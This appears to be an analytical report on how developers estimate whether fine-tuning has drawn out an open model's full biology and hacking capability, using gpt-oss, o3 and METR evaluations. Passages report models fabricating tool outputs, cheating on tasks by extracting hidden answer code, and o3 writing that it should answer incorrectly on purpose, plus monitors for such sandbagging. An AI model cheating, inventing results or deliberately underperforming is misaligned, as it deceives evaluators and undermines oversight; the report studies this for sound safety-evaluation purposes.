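Both rows have the same scores, 20 and 18, so a developer who compared only the scores would see equally good agreement. Comparing the lists of solved tasks shows that the second team adds 3 tasks to the first team's 20 when they have 15 in common, but 9 tasks when they have 9 in common. Those 9 additional tasks are direct evidence that the first team's elicitation was not saturated.

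The estimate requires both teams to start from the same model, take the same test and work within similar budgets. It also assumes that all the tasks the teams' methods could solve are equally easy for a given team, and that one team's success on a task does not make the other's more likely. The total excludes tasks that neither team's methods could ever solve, even if an attacker with different methods could solve them.

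Shared methods make the estimate too low. Suppose that 40 tasks are within reach and that two independent teams would both succeed on about 9 of them. If both teams train on the same public puzzles, they will tend to succeed on the same tasks, and the overlap might rise to 15. The formula then gives 24 instead of 40. Two teams that follow the same published recipe could succeed on almost exactly the same tasks and miss the same 16 or 17.

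Differences in difficulty have the same effect, even if the teams work independently. Suppose that 15 of the 40 tasks are easy and both teams solve them all. Of the 25 hard tasks, one team solves 5 and the other solves 3. By chance, an average of 0.6 hard tasks would be solved by both teams, so the total overlap would be 15.6 and the estimate about 23. A developer could reduce this error by making separate estimates for easy and hard tasks, but with so few hard tasks solved, the estimate for hard tasks would be very uncertain.

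The estimate is also imprecise when the numbers are small. If two teams score 20 and 18, an overlap of 7 gives an estimate of 51 tasks, while an overlap of 11 gives 33. Shared methods and uneven task difficulty both push the estimate down, so a high estimate is a stronger reason to continue elicitation than a low one is to stop.

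## Comparison with stronger models and human experts

A developer can also compare its fine-tuned model with a reference model, whose capability has already been assessed. OpenAI's main reference for gpt-oss was o3, a stronger closed model that it had judged below the High threshold in biology and hacking. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with human experts.

### Closeness and rank

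Comparing a fine-tuned model with stronger models or human experts can support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. If the model comes close to a stronger related model, further fine-tuning would probably add little. If it ranks below a model or expert that is itself below the danger threshold, it is below the threshold too.

When a fine-tuned model scores close to a stronger model, that is evidence that fine-tuning has brought out most of its capability. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with RL techniques similar to those it used for o3, which is stronger on most general tests. The o3 score is therefore a rough guide to what OpenAI's methods can get out of a better model, and gpt-oss is unlikely to score far above it. But a weaker model with specialised training can overtake a stronger generalist, so gpt-oss might still improve by more than the 3 points that separate it from o3.

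A model's rank against a reference model can show that it is below the threshold even when elicitation is not saturated. The developer in the first invented example had a threshold of 70, a measured score of 52 and an attacker who could reach 63. Suppose it also has a reference model that scores 65 and is known to be below the threshold. The developer's elicitation is 11 tasks short, but the attacker's 63 is still under 65. Because the fine-tuned model scores 13 tasks below the reference, the attacker's version will also rank below it as long as the shortfall is less than 13 tasks. If the attacker could reach 68, the attacker's version would outscore the reference even though the model the developer tested ranks below it.

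A higher score tends to be better evidence that fine-tuning has brought out the model's full capability, but it leaves less room below the reference. A score of 64 would suggest that the model has little left to gain, but it would be only one task below the reference score of 65. A score of 30 would leave 35 tasks of room but give no sign that the training had worked. The distance from the reference to the threshold adds room, but outsiders can't measure it for o3 because OpenAI has not published the thresholds that METR asked for.

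### The biology results

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3. They treated o3's score as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from closed models by tricking them into answering or by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, which shows how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

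The table gives the results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The expert scores come from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Below | Within noise of all three | Above the approximate baseline of 20% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 1 point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) |
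| ProtocolQA | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below | Significantly above all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing | No combined baseline |

SecureBio's tests cover work with dangerous pathogens (HPCT), basic molecular biology (MBCT), troubleshooting in virology (VCT) and rare specialist knowledge (WCB).

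The released gpt-oss without its browser is the closest match to how OpenAI tested the other open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of this version of gpt-oss.

The model card differs from the paper in several places. In the card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on Tacit Knowledge, while in the paper gpt-oss scores one point higher. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable. A one-point difference would not affect the decision. The card also says the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 in SecureBio's assessment, while the paper describes the two as similar. These statements could both be right, because the card's comparison covers more of SecureBio's work than these four tests.

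A more confusing difference is in how the sources describe the experts' score of 54% on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile, which would mean that about one expert in five did better. In the model card, it is the "consensus" score, and the median is 42%. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the consensus is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn, and pooled answers of this kind can beat nearly every individual. The difference doesn't matter for gpt-oss, since every model scored below even the median, but it would matter a good deal for a model that scored 55%.

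Whether a model counts as expert can also depend on the choice of baseline. On Tacit Knowledge, all the models in the model card beat the 80th-percentile expert and none reached the consensus baseline, so a developer could truthfully describe the same score as better than most experts or as below the expert baseline. On the virology test, the average expert scored 40% on the version in the model card and 22% on the updated version in the paper.

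Human scores can help set a threshold, but they are weak evidence about whether fine-tuning has brought out all of a model's capability. There is no particular reason for a model's improvement to stop at or just below the level of a PhD biologist.

### The hacking results

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3. They used the ordinary version of o3 because it refused just 0.7% of the time. They did not test any other open-weight model on hacking, so their results do not show how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do with models available for download.

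On the college-level challenges, o3 came first and the released gpt-oss second. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3. OpenAI describes this as "comparable performance" in the model card, while the paper emphasises that gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test. Either description fits a gap of that size, but "comparable" suggests little is left to gain, and "below" suggests the model is safely under the threshold.

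The five simulated networks do not help to rank the models, because every model scored zero on them without assistance. Wallace and colleagues add "unless they were given hints", which implies that some models succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even then. The discrepancy matters because the hints are a rough plan of attack, which an attacker with some training could supply. A model that can carry out a plan but not devise one could still be useful to such a person.

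Even the scores of zero don't rule out some ability to succeed. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 for each scenario, 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. At 9.5%, an attacker who made 12 attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Whether the references had equal effort

OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune o3 for these comparisons. Wallace and colleagues expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so a model that still beats it is probably more capable. This strengthens the argument from rank, but it weakens the argument from closeness because a fully elicited o3 might have been much further ahead. For example, if the same training had added 6 points to o3's hacking score, the gap would have been 9 points instead of 3.

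Even less effort went into drawing out the open-weight models' capabilities. Wallace and colleagues concede that they neither fine-tuned these models nor gave them the same tools, and so underestimate their worst-case capabilities. In the online version of the model card, OpenAI adds that it used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past refusals, on all three models. On the long-form biology questions, gpt-oss had a browser and the three open-weight models it was compared with did not. As a partial remedy, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much browsing could add to an open-weight model.

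This unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. Suppose fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 50 to 55, while a rival that wasn't fine-tuned scores 53. The release seems to advance the frontier by 2 points, but if fine-tuning would also have raised the rival by 5, to 58, the release doesn't advance it at all. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not much advance the open-weight frontier in biology is therefore better supported than it appears from the raw scores. The comparison doesn't show how much more capable an attacker could make gpt-oss.

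### Whether o3 was really below the threshold

The argument from rank also fails if the developer has misclassified the reference model. The margin for error was wider in hacking, where OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High, than in biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-locking experiments described earlier, has doubted whether o3 was below the High threshold. If o3 was above it, gpt-oss could rank below o3 and still be above the threshold.

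Rank is also ambiguous when a model is ahead on one test and behind on another. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3 on average, but an average could hide a lead in the one skill that an attacker lacks. It probably didn't here, since the 1-point lead was on a multiple-choice test and o3 was ahead on both tests of debugging laboratory protocols, where models were furthest behind the experts.

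### From test scores to real attacks

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins, so the comparison is useful only if the models would rank the same way on real tasks. OpenAI's general benchmarks suggest how much a gap can vary by subject. These scores are for the released gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | gpt-oss | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024, with tools) | 96.6% | 95.2% |
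| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6% | 59.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 19.0% | 24.9% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 69.1% |
| General knowledge in 14 languages | 81.3% | 88.8% |

o3 scores higher than gpt-oss on every test except maths, where both models are near the top of the scale. The gap ranges from 1.4 points in favour of gpt-oss to 7.5 points in favour of o3, so the 3-point gap on hacking puzzles doesn't reliably predict the gap on a real intrusion.

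Fine-tuning probably makes gpt-oss look closer to o3 than it would be in practice. OpenAI trained it on puzzles and protocol errors that resemble the tests, which may raise its scores more than its underlying skill. gpt-oss also can't read images, which would limit its use in a laboratory. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they left out factors that could favor gpt-oss, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and run.

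### Noise in small tests

TroubleshootingBench scores models on 52 questions. If a model gets 30% of them right, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 52) ≈ 0.125

That is about 12 points either way, so the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. OpenAI's indicative threshold on this test, 36.4%, is inside that range. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of scores from only 12 experts and so depends mainly on one or two of them.

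The other biology tests have more questions, but still too few to make small differences in score reliable. The next table gives the margin of error for a score of 30%, treating each question as either right or wrong.

| Test | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 | 12.5 points |
| WCB | 70 | 10.7 points |
| VCT, text-only questions | 101 | 8.9 points |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 8.6 points |
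| MBCT | 200 | 6.4 points |

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score. If the scores are near 30% and come from separate samples of 52 questions, they have to differ by about 18 points to be statistically significant. Since the models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them better by looking only at the questions that just one of them solves. Suppose one model solves 16 questions and another solves 21. If the better model solves the same 16 and 5 more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 6% of the time. If it instead solves 12 that the other misses and misses 7 that the other solves, equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 36% of the time, so the 5-question lead is very weak evidence that it is better.

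Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss was significantly better than the open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, so that lead was presumably large. Its lead of 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests is less certain. Averaging four tests reduces the noise, but if HPCT has about 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two models' averages is still roughly 6 points unless the models are compared question by question.

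The paper's confidence intervals for the hacking tests are probably too narrow. They come from resampling the attempts at each challenge while keeping the challenges fixed, so they account for luck in the attempts but not in which challenges were on the test. They also run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals, although the paper labels them 95%. The paper acknowledges that the noise makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. A 3-point gap on the professional challenges is therefore consistent with o3 being clearly better or with no real difference.

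### The share of the gap recovered

A developer who wants to express closeness as a number can calculate how much of the distance to the reference the training has covered:

share recovered = (fine-tuned score − base score) / (reference score − base score)

If the model scores 30 before fine-tuning and 42 after, and the reference scores 50, the share of the gap closed is 12 / 20 = 0.6. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a stronger model's outputs, and their figure of about 40% is the same kind of measure. Because the share is a proportion, a developer can use it to compare progress on tests of different difficulty. It does not show how much the model has left to gain, as three invented cases illustrate.

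| Base | Fine-tuned | Reference | Share recovered | Attacker's ceiling | Left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | 50 | 0.6 | 43 | 1 |
| 30 | 42 | 50 | 0.6 | 49 | 7 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 60 | 10 |

With a ceiling of 43, elicitation is practically saturated, even though the model recovered only 0.6 of the gap. The reference may be larger or have learned from better data, and no practical amount of fine-tuning would make up the difference. With a ceiling of 49, the model recovered the same share of the gap, but the developer missed 7 points. In the last case, the model matches its reference and can still gain 10 points, perhaps because nobody had elicited the reference well. The model Oak similarly exceeded its supposed ceiling.

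Using the released model's score as the base can also inflate the share if that model refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on Gryphon Free Response. Suppose that removing the refusals raises a model's score from 0 to 40, further training raises it to 42, and the reference scores 50. The share is 0.84 when measured from zero but only 0.2 when measured from the version without refusals, which better reflects how much skill the training added.

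When the base model scores close to the reference, the share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is too unstable to use. If the scores are 46 before training, 47 after it and 50 for the reference, the share is 0.25, but a one-point error in the fine-tuned score would change it to 0 or 0.5. The hacking tests are close to this situation because fine-tuning barely changed the score and the gap to o3 was small.

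### How references go out of date

A reference model can go out of date during testing. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 because R1 was the strongest open-weight model available at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI had finished, and in OpenAI's follow-up tests they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. A comparison with R1 alone would have overstated how much the release of gpt-oss added.

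By April 2026, o3 was no longer close to the frontier. That month, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same family of tests it had used for gpt-oss. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the same month, gives scores on three of those tests for Muse Spark and two other closed models. The two teams ran their tests separately, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

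| Test | GPT-5.5 | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 48.0% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 55.7% | 63.0% | 64.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on WCB. It beat every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two WCB questions. SecureBio notes that it was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert on VCT, which means o3 had not.

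We can't subtract the 2025 results for gpt-oss and o3 from these figures, because some of the tests have changed. Wallace and colleagues used 101 text-only questions from VCT, while the GPT-5.5 score covers all 322 questions, many of which include images. WCB has grown from 70 to 96 questions. Measuring how far o3 has fallen behind would require running it again on the current versions.

Expert baselines have also become outdated. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes models matching and then passing human experts on several biology benchmarks within two years. When all the leading models outscore every expert on a test, "above expert level" no longer distinguishes between them.

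Open-weight models have also advanced. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on tests of the steps most likely to hold an attacker back. The best of the three scored 56.3% on biological threats, against 50.0% for Muse Spark, and 53.3% on chemical threats, against 66.7%. Both scored 92.0% on carrying out an operation. Meta had judged that Muse Spark, before safeguards, probably reached Meta's "high risk" level in chemistry and biology. An open-weight model that nearly matches Muse Spark is a far higher baseline than DeepSeek R1 was, so a new release could look harmless by comparison and still be dangerous.

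### What an assessor would need now

The new closed models can't simply replace o3 as the reference. The argument from rank requires a reference below the threshold, and Muse Spark is probably not below it in biology by Meta's own standard. A new open-weight model could therefore score well below Muse Spark and still be dangerous. As long as the threshold stays the same, o3 remains a valid reference for any model that scores below o3, but a strong 2026 model might score higher even before fine-tuning.

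An assessor would want two references, the strongest model known to be below the threshold and the weakest known to be above it. Suppose they score 65 and 74. A fine-tuned model whose ceiling is 60 is probably below the threshold, and one that has already scored 80 is probably above it. If a model scores 70, the assessor can't place it by comparison and would need more direct evidence, such as a trial of how much the model helps novices. OpenAI could have tried something like this in 2025 by comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent as well as with o3.

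For hacking, Muse Spark might serve as the lower of the two references, since Meta rated its cyber risk "moderate or lower". It solved 65.4% of the Cybench puzzles on a single attempt, compared with a reported 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. But Meta's risk levels differ from OpenAI's, so an assessor would have to check that a model below Meta's threshold is also below the threshold that applies.

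For the argument from closeness, the reference should instead be a stronger model from the same developer, given the same fine-tuning and tools. The reference model should also be helpful-only, because refusals now distort many comparisons. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered, and Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its biology comparison because it refused so often. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 8 right, it scores 8% when refusals count as failures and 80% when they are excluded. The 10 it answers may also be easier than the rest, so neither score would be a sound reference for a model that answers everything.

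## Expert review of the tasks the model still fails

Two fine-tuned models can each fail 60 tasks out of 100 for very different reasons. One may lack the necessary skill, while the other plans the right steps but keeps making the same mistake with a tool, which an attacker could fix in an afternoon. Because their scores are identical, comparing them with a reference model's score can't distinguish the two cases. Someone has to read the failed attempts and work out what would have made each one succeed.

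The reviewer reads a transcript that records the instructions, the model's reasoning, every command it gave and every result it received. If an attacker could easily remove the cause of many failures, elicitation is not saturated, even if the training curve is flat. If nearly all the failures happen because the model lacks skills that several kinds of training have failed to teach it, the developer has a stronger case that little is left to gain.

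### Six causes of failure

| Cause | Example | Could an attacker fix it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to examine a program because it looks like part of an attack | Yes, with a little anti-refusal training |
| Tool or scaffold fault | The model gives a sensible command in a format the scaffold can't read | Usually, by correcting the software or the instructions |
| Faulty question or grader | The model gives a right answer that the marking key doesn't list | Nothing to fix, since the fault exists only in the test |
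| Poor planning | The model spends most of its time on one slow command, then guesses | Sometimes, with reminders, a better scaffold or more attempts |
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know how an obscure file format works | Yes if a document explains it, but not if only a few practitioners know |
| Missing skill | The model has the facts and the time but can't work out how to combine them | Usually not, and perhaps not at any price |

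Refusals and tool faults are usually spurious failures, meaning an attacker could easily remove the cause. Failures caused by faulty questions are also spurious, because a real attack isn't marked against an answer key. For the other three causes, whether a failure is spurious depends on the attacker. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model has a seven-figure budget and could hire engineers to build a scaffold that keeps track of time, but a student might not be able to build one.

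Some causes of failure look alike in a transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, distinguish hard refusals, where the model openly declines, from soft refusals, where it stops working without explaining why. A soft refusal is easy to mistake for poor planning. A developer can expose many refusals by testing a version of the model with only anti-refusal training, as OpenAI did after METR asked it to separate refusals from inability.

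Reviewers also need to know how the testers set up the task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) illustrates this with a quality check on the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles. The agents had a command line and a Python interpreter, and nobody told them explicitly that they were being evaluated. Without such details, a reviewer can't tell whether an agent ignored a useful tool or never had it.

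Spurious failures can lower a score substantially. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from published evaluations, including some where tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in METR's software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict grader on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly 50% of performance on a measure that requires the agent to succeed in all five attempts. In each of these cases somebody looked and found a problem, so they don't show how large the error is in a typical test.

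### METR's procedure for spurious failures

METR's guidance on elicitation is based on the idea that a tester can't make every improvement an attacker might make, but can estimate the effect of the easy ones. The tester does basic fine-tuning and builds a reasonable scaffold, using a development set of tasks. They then sort the remaining failures into three groups.

Spurious failures are those that a little training, a change to the scaffold or a bug fix would remove on almost any task. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to recognise them, and they should recur. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. The guidance calls the third group tradeoffs, because a fix that helps on one task may do harm on another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens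 on a long one.

The tester tries to reduce all three kinds of failure on the development set, then runs the held-out test. If a spurious failure appears there, the tester can fix the fault and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the model continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures on the held-out test still count as failures. The tester may treat tradeoffs either way, but should leave them uncorrected on the test only after trying to fix them on the development set.

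METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do this within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. It also warns that calling a real failure spurious makes the estimate too high, and that overlooking a fixable fault makes it too low. METR based the categories on its experience of testing models and had not confirmed by experiment that they are natural groups, so the line between a real and a spurious failure is partly a matter of judgement.

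### What METR found in its own tests

METR's tests of two open-weight models in early 2025 show that a released model can have many fixable failures. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) reports that the model sometimes repeated the same action many times, invented the results of commands, and misread its own scores because of simple arithmetic mistakes. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but not for this one. Performance improved significantly with a more complex scaffold, in which the model proposed several actions and rated them before choosing one.

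DeepSeek R1 had similar problems. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), it sometimes claimed to have used a tool and made up the output, and it sometimes gave no command, or several, when asked for exactly one. It was bad at recovering from its mistakes, and METR thought it might have done better by starting again. Less than a week of work on the scaffold noticeably improved its performance on the development set.

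METR suspected that basic training to act as an agent could significantly improve both models, though it did not try this. But in its report on V3, METR also speculated that much more elicitation, including such training, would not significantly change the results. These claims could both be true if fixing these faults would help on many tasks but still leave V3 behind the best closed models of the time. METR could not say with confidence whether its scores showed either model's full capability.

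In November 2025, METR measured the effect of faulty tasks while testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed OpenAI model for programming. METR's main measure was the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR read many of an earlier version's failed attempts and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have.

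METR also looked for undeserved successes. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. The table shows how the two decisions affected the result.

| Treatment | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | about 3 h 50 min |
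| Cheating counts as success, seven tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |

Removing the seven tasks raised the model's time horizon by about 28% and GPT-5's by about the same proportion. The faults therefore distorted the absolute level much more than the comparison between the two models. They might not matter to an argument that one model ranks below another, but they would matter to an argument about how far a model is from a fixed threshold. Even the highest figure in the table is within the first figure's confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

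METR called its review of failures "highly biased", because reading only failures can reveal missed successes but not undeserved ones. Overestimating capability is the safer error when a developer needs an upper bound, but the result is no longer a best estimate. For a best estimate, the developer also has to read the successes. For example, Kirgis and colleagues report cases in which agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs. Automatic graders can also accept poor work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with manual review on 18 software tasks to see how much they differed.

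By June 2026, how evaluators treated cheating could affect a result more than everything else in the evaluation. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

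METR had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, so the 95% interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. An attempt that succeeds by cheating does not show whether the model could have done the task properly. The most direct remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, as with a spurious failure.

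### OpenAI's account of the hacking failures

Wallace and colleagues read gpt-oss's failures in hacking and concluded that most were failures of general agentic capability, the ability to carry out a long task with tools, and had little to do with hacking itself. They describe four common problems:

- The model managed its time badly. It misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited for slow commands, or gave up early and guessed.
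- It had trouble using tools, including errors in parsing.
- It did not follow instructions well, and on the simulated networks it made too little use of the hints it had received.
- It abandoned promising approaches too soon.

It also left the web browser unused in 74% of attempts and made progress with it in only 4%, according to a second model that OpenAI used to classify the attempts. If both figures are shares of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts where the model tried it. OpenAI's block on websites with solutions may also have removed some legitimate help. An attacker would face no such block, but a new target may have no published solution.

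In OpenAI's interpretation, a further round of training on hacking puzzles could add little after gpt-oss's extensive agentic training. The malicious fine-tuning partly supports this. It rewarded the model for solving puzzles with a terminal, so better use of time and tools should have earned more reward. The training therefore had a chance to correct the model's poor use of them, if that was easy to correct.

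On the opposing interpretation, better scaffolds or more agentic training would repair these faults. A scaffold can display the remaining time, stop a slow command, explain a formatting error or remind the model of an unused hint. By METR's criteria, parsing errors and guessing with plenty of time left would probably count as spurious failures. Dropping an approach too soon is closer to a tradeoff, because a model that has learned to persist may waste time on hopeless approaches. The training that failed to correct these habits used only 264 puzzles and a simple scaffold.

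METR's results suggest that a new scaffold helps less when a model has already had a lot of agentic training. A more elaborate scaffold helped DeepSeek-V3, which behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had much more agentic training, and the two alternative scaffolds METR tried with it seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on many software and research tasks before release, so gpt-oss probably has less to gain from a new scaffold than DeepSeek-V3 had. But OpenAI's scaffold was basic, while METR's usual one had gone through many rounds of improvement, so a better scaffold may still help gpt-oss.

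The possible gain depends on how many failures each problem caused, which Wallace and colleagues do not report. Suppose the model fails 60 of 100 puzzles and 40 of those failures involve poor use of time or tools. Fixing those problems would raise the score by 4 points if the model then solved one in ten of the 40 puzzles, and by 20 points if it solved half. Even a 4-point gain is more than the 3-point gap between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3.

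OpenAI could have tested this by making the repairs and running the failed puzzles again. It would also have needed to rerun them without the repairs, since the model would solve some on a second attempt by luck. If each failed puzzle has a 10% chance of being solved on a new attempt, rerunning 60 of them will produce about 6 successes without any repair. The effect of the repairs is therefore the difference in successes between the two sets of reruns.

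### Protocol debugging in biology

In biology, the model was weak at debugging laboratory protocols, so OpenAI gave it extra training on errors that o3 had inserted. This is a stronger response to a remaining failure than arguing about its cause, because a large improvement would have proved that the failure was fixable.

The model still fell short of the experts on both protocol tests. The way OpenAI built one of them, TroubleshootingBench, suggests why the errors o3 inserted may have given the model poor practice. Specialists wrote down protocols that they had personally used and that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone performed a step wrongly. Many of the questions depend on physical details that people learn by doing the work. A language model inserting errors into published protocols might seldom produce mistakes involving such details.

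Biologists could read the wrong answers to find out whether the remaining gap reflects missing skill or missing knowledge. They would record whether the model misunderstood the protocol, lacked a practical fact, or had the facts but drew the wrong conclusion. An attacker might find a missing fact in a book or get it from an experienced colleague, whereas the other two errors would point to a problem with reasoning. OpenAI did not publish such a breakdown. Some answers marked wrong on the other test, ProtocolQA, might also turn out to be right, since a language model graded its short answers.

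### Turning a review into an adjusted score

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Reviewers choose 30 of the 60 failures at random, read them and judge that the attacker could cheaply fix 9. If the same proportion holds for all 60, the adjusted score is:

40 + 60 × (9 / 30) = 58

The estimate is rough because the sample is small. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% range of about 17% to 48% for the fixable share. Across all 60 failures, that means 10 to 29 extra successes and an adjusted score of 50% to 69%. The true range is somewhat narrower because the reviewers have already read half of the failures. Reading the other 30 would remove the sampling error, but not any errors in the reviewers' judgement.

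Under the threshold of 70 from the earlier examples, the model passes at 58 but has almost no margin at 69. The calculation assumes every repaired attempt would succeed, but an agent that gets past a tool error may fail at the next step. If only half of the repaired attempts succeed, the adjusted score is 49. The adjustment can also be too low, because it leaves out any new skill an attacker could add by training.

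### How reviewers can go wrong

Reviewers often disagree about which failures are fixable. Suppose two people read the same 30 failures. One marks 9 as fixable, the other marks 12, and 6 of these are the same. They agree on 21 of the 30, or 70%, but people marking failures at random at the same rates would agree on 54%. Counting only the failures that both marked gives an adjusted score of 52, while counting those that either marked gives 70, which reaches the threshold. The developer should therefore report both scores, or at least say how the reviewers settled their differences.

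Hindsight makes failures look easier to fix than they were. A reviewer who knows the solution can see that the model ran the right command at step 12 and then abandoned that approach, but the model may have had ten other options that looked just as good at the time. OpenAI's remark that gpt-oss gave up on promising approaches may have this problem, since a reviewer may call an approach promising only after learning that it works. One way to check is to show an expert the transcript up to step 12, without the solution, and ask what they would do next.

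The model's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer, because it may not describe what led to the answer. In a simple example, DeepSeek R1 invented tool results, which a reviewer can catch by comparing the reasoning with the record of commands. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 wrote that it should intentionally answer physics questions incorrectly, but a model could also hold back without writing that it was doing so. METR's automatic monitor flagged 7 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this behaviour, and human reviewers judged all 7 to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so the lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring.

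Reviewers who work for the developer usually know which answer would allow the release. If the unadjusted score is 62 and the threshold is 70, they can decide the outcome by classifying a few doubtful failures as missing skill. The developer can limit this by writing the classification rules before anyone reads the transcripts and by hiding the scores and the threshold from the reviewers. METR's guidance also suggests that a third party check the summary of why each attempt failed. An outside reviewer may have the opposite bias if finding a missed danger would make the review look more valuable.

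Most large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them for refusals, tool faults and characteristic mistakes. Reading that many at 20 minutes each would take more than 2,000 hours. Automatic classifiers can do the first pass, but people still need to check their output. In METR's search for cheating, nearly half of the flagged attempts were innocent.

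### Estimating capability from successful attempts

Once a model solves nearly every task on a test, few failures are left to review. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that evaluators can still learn from such a test, such as how reliable an agent is and how much of its success comes from the scaffold. In October 2026, researchers at LASR Labs, the AI Security Institute and other organisations used transcripts of solved tasks to predict how models would do on harder ones (*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*).

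They simulated the problem with existing tests in science, mathematics, programming and hacking. For each half-year, they treated the tasks that the three strongest earlier models had all solved as the saturated part of the test. They set aside the harder tasks to measure each new model's capability on a scale that accounts for each task's difficulty. They gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to the easier tasks, so the methods could not use differences in the number of right answers.

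The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares many pairs of transcripts and the researchers convert the comparisons into a capability estimate. Across 16 models, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the earlier ones. The baseline's typical error was therefore roughly 2.3 times as large. The gain over the baseline was statistically clear in programming and hacking, but not in science or mathematics.

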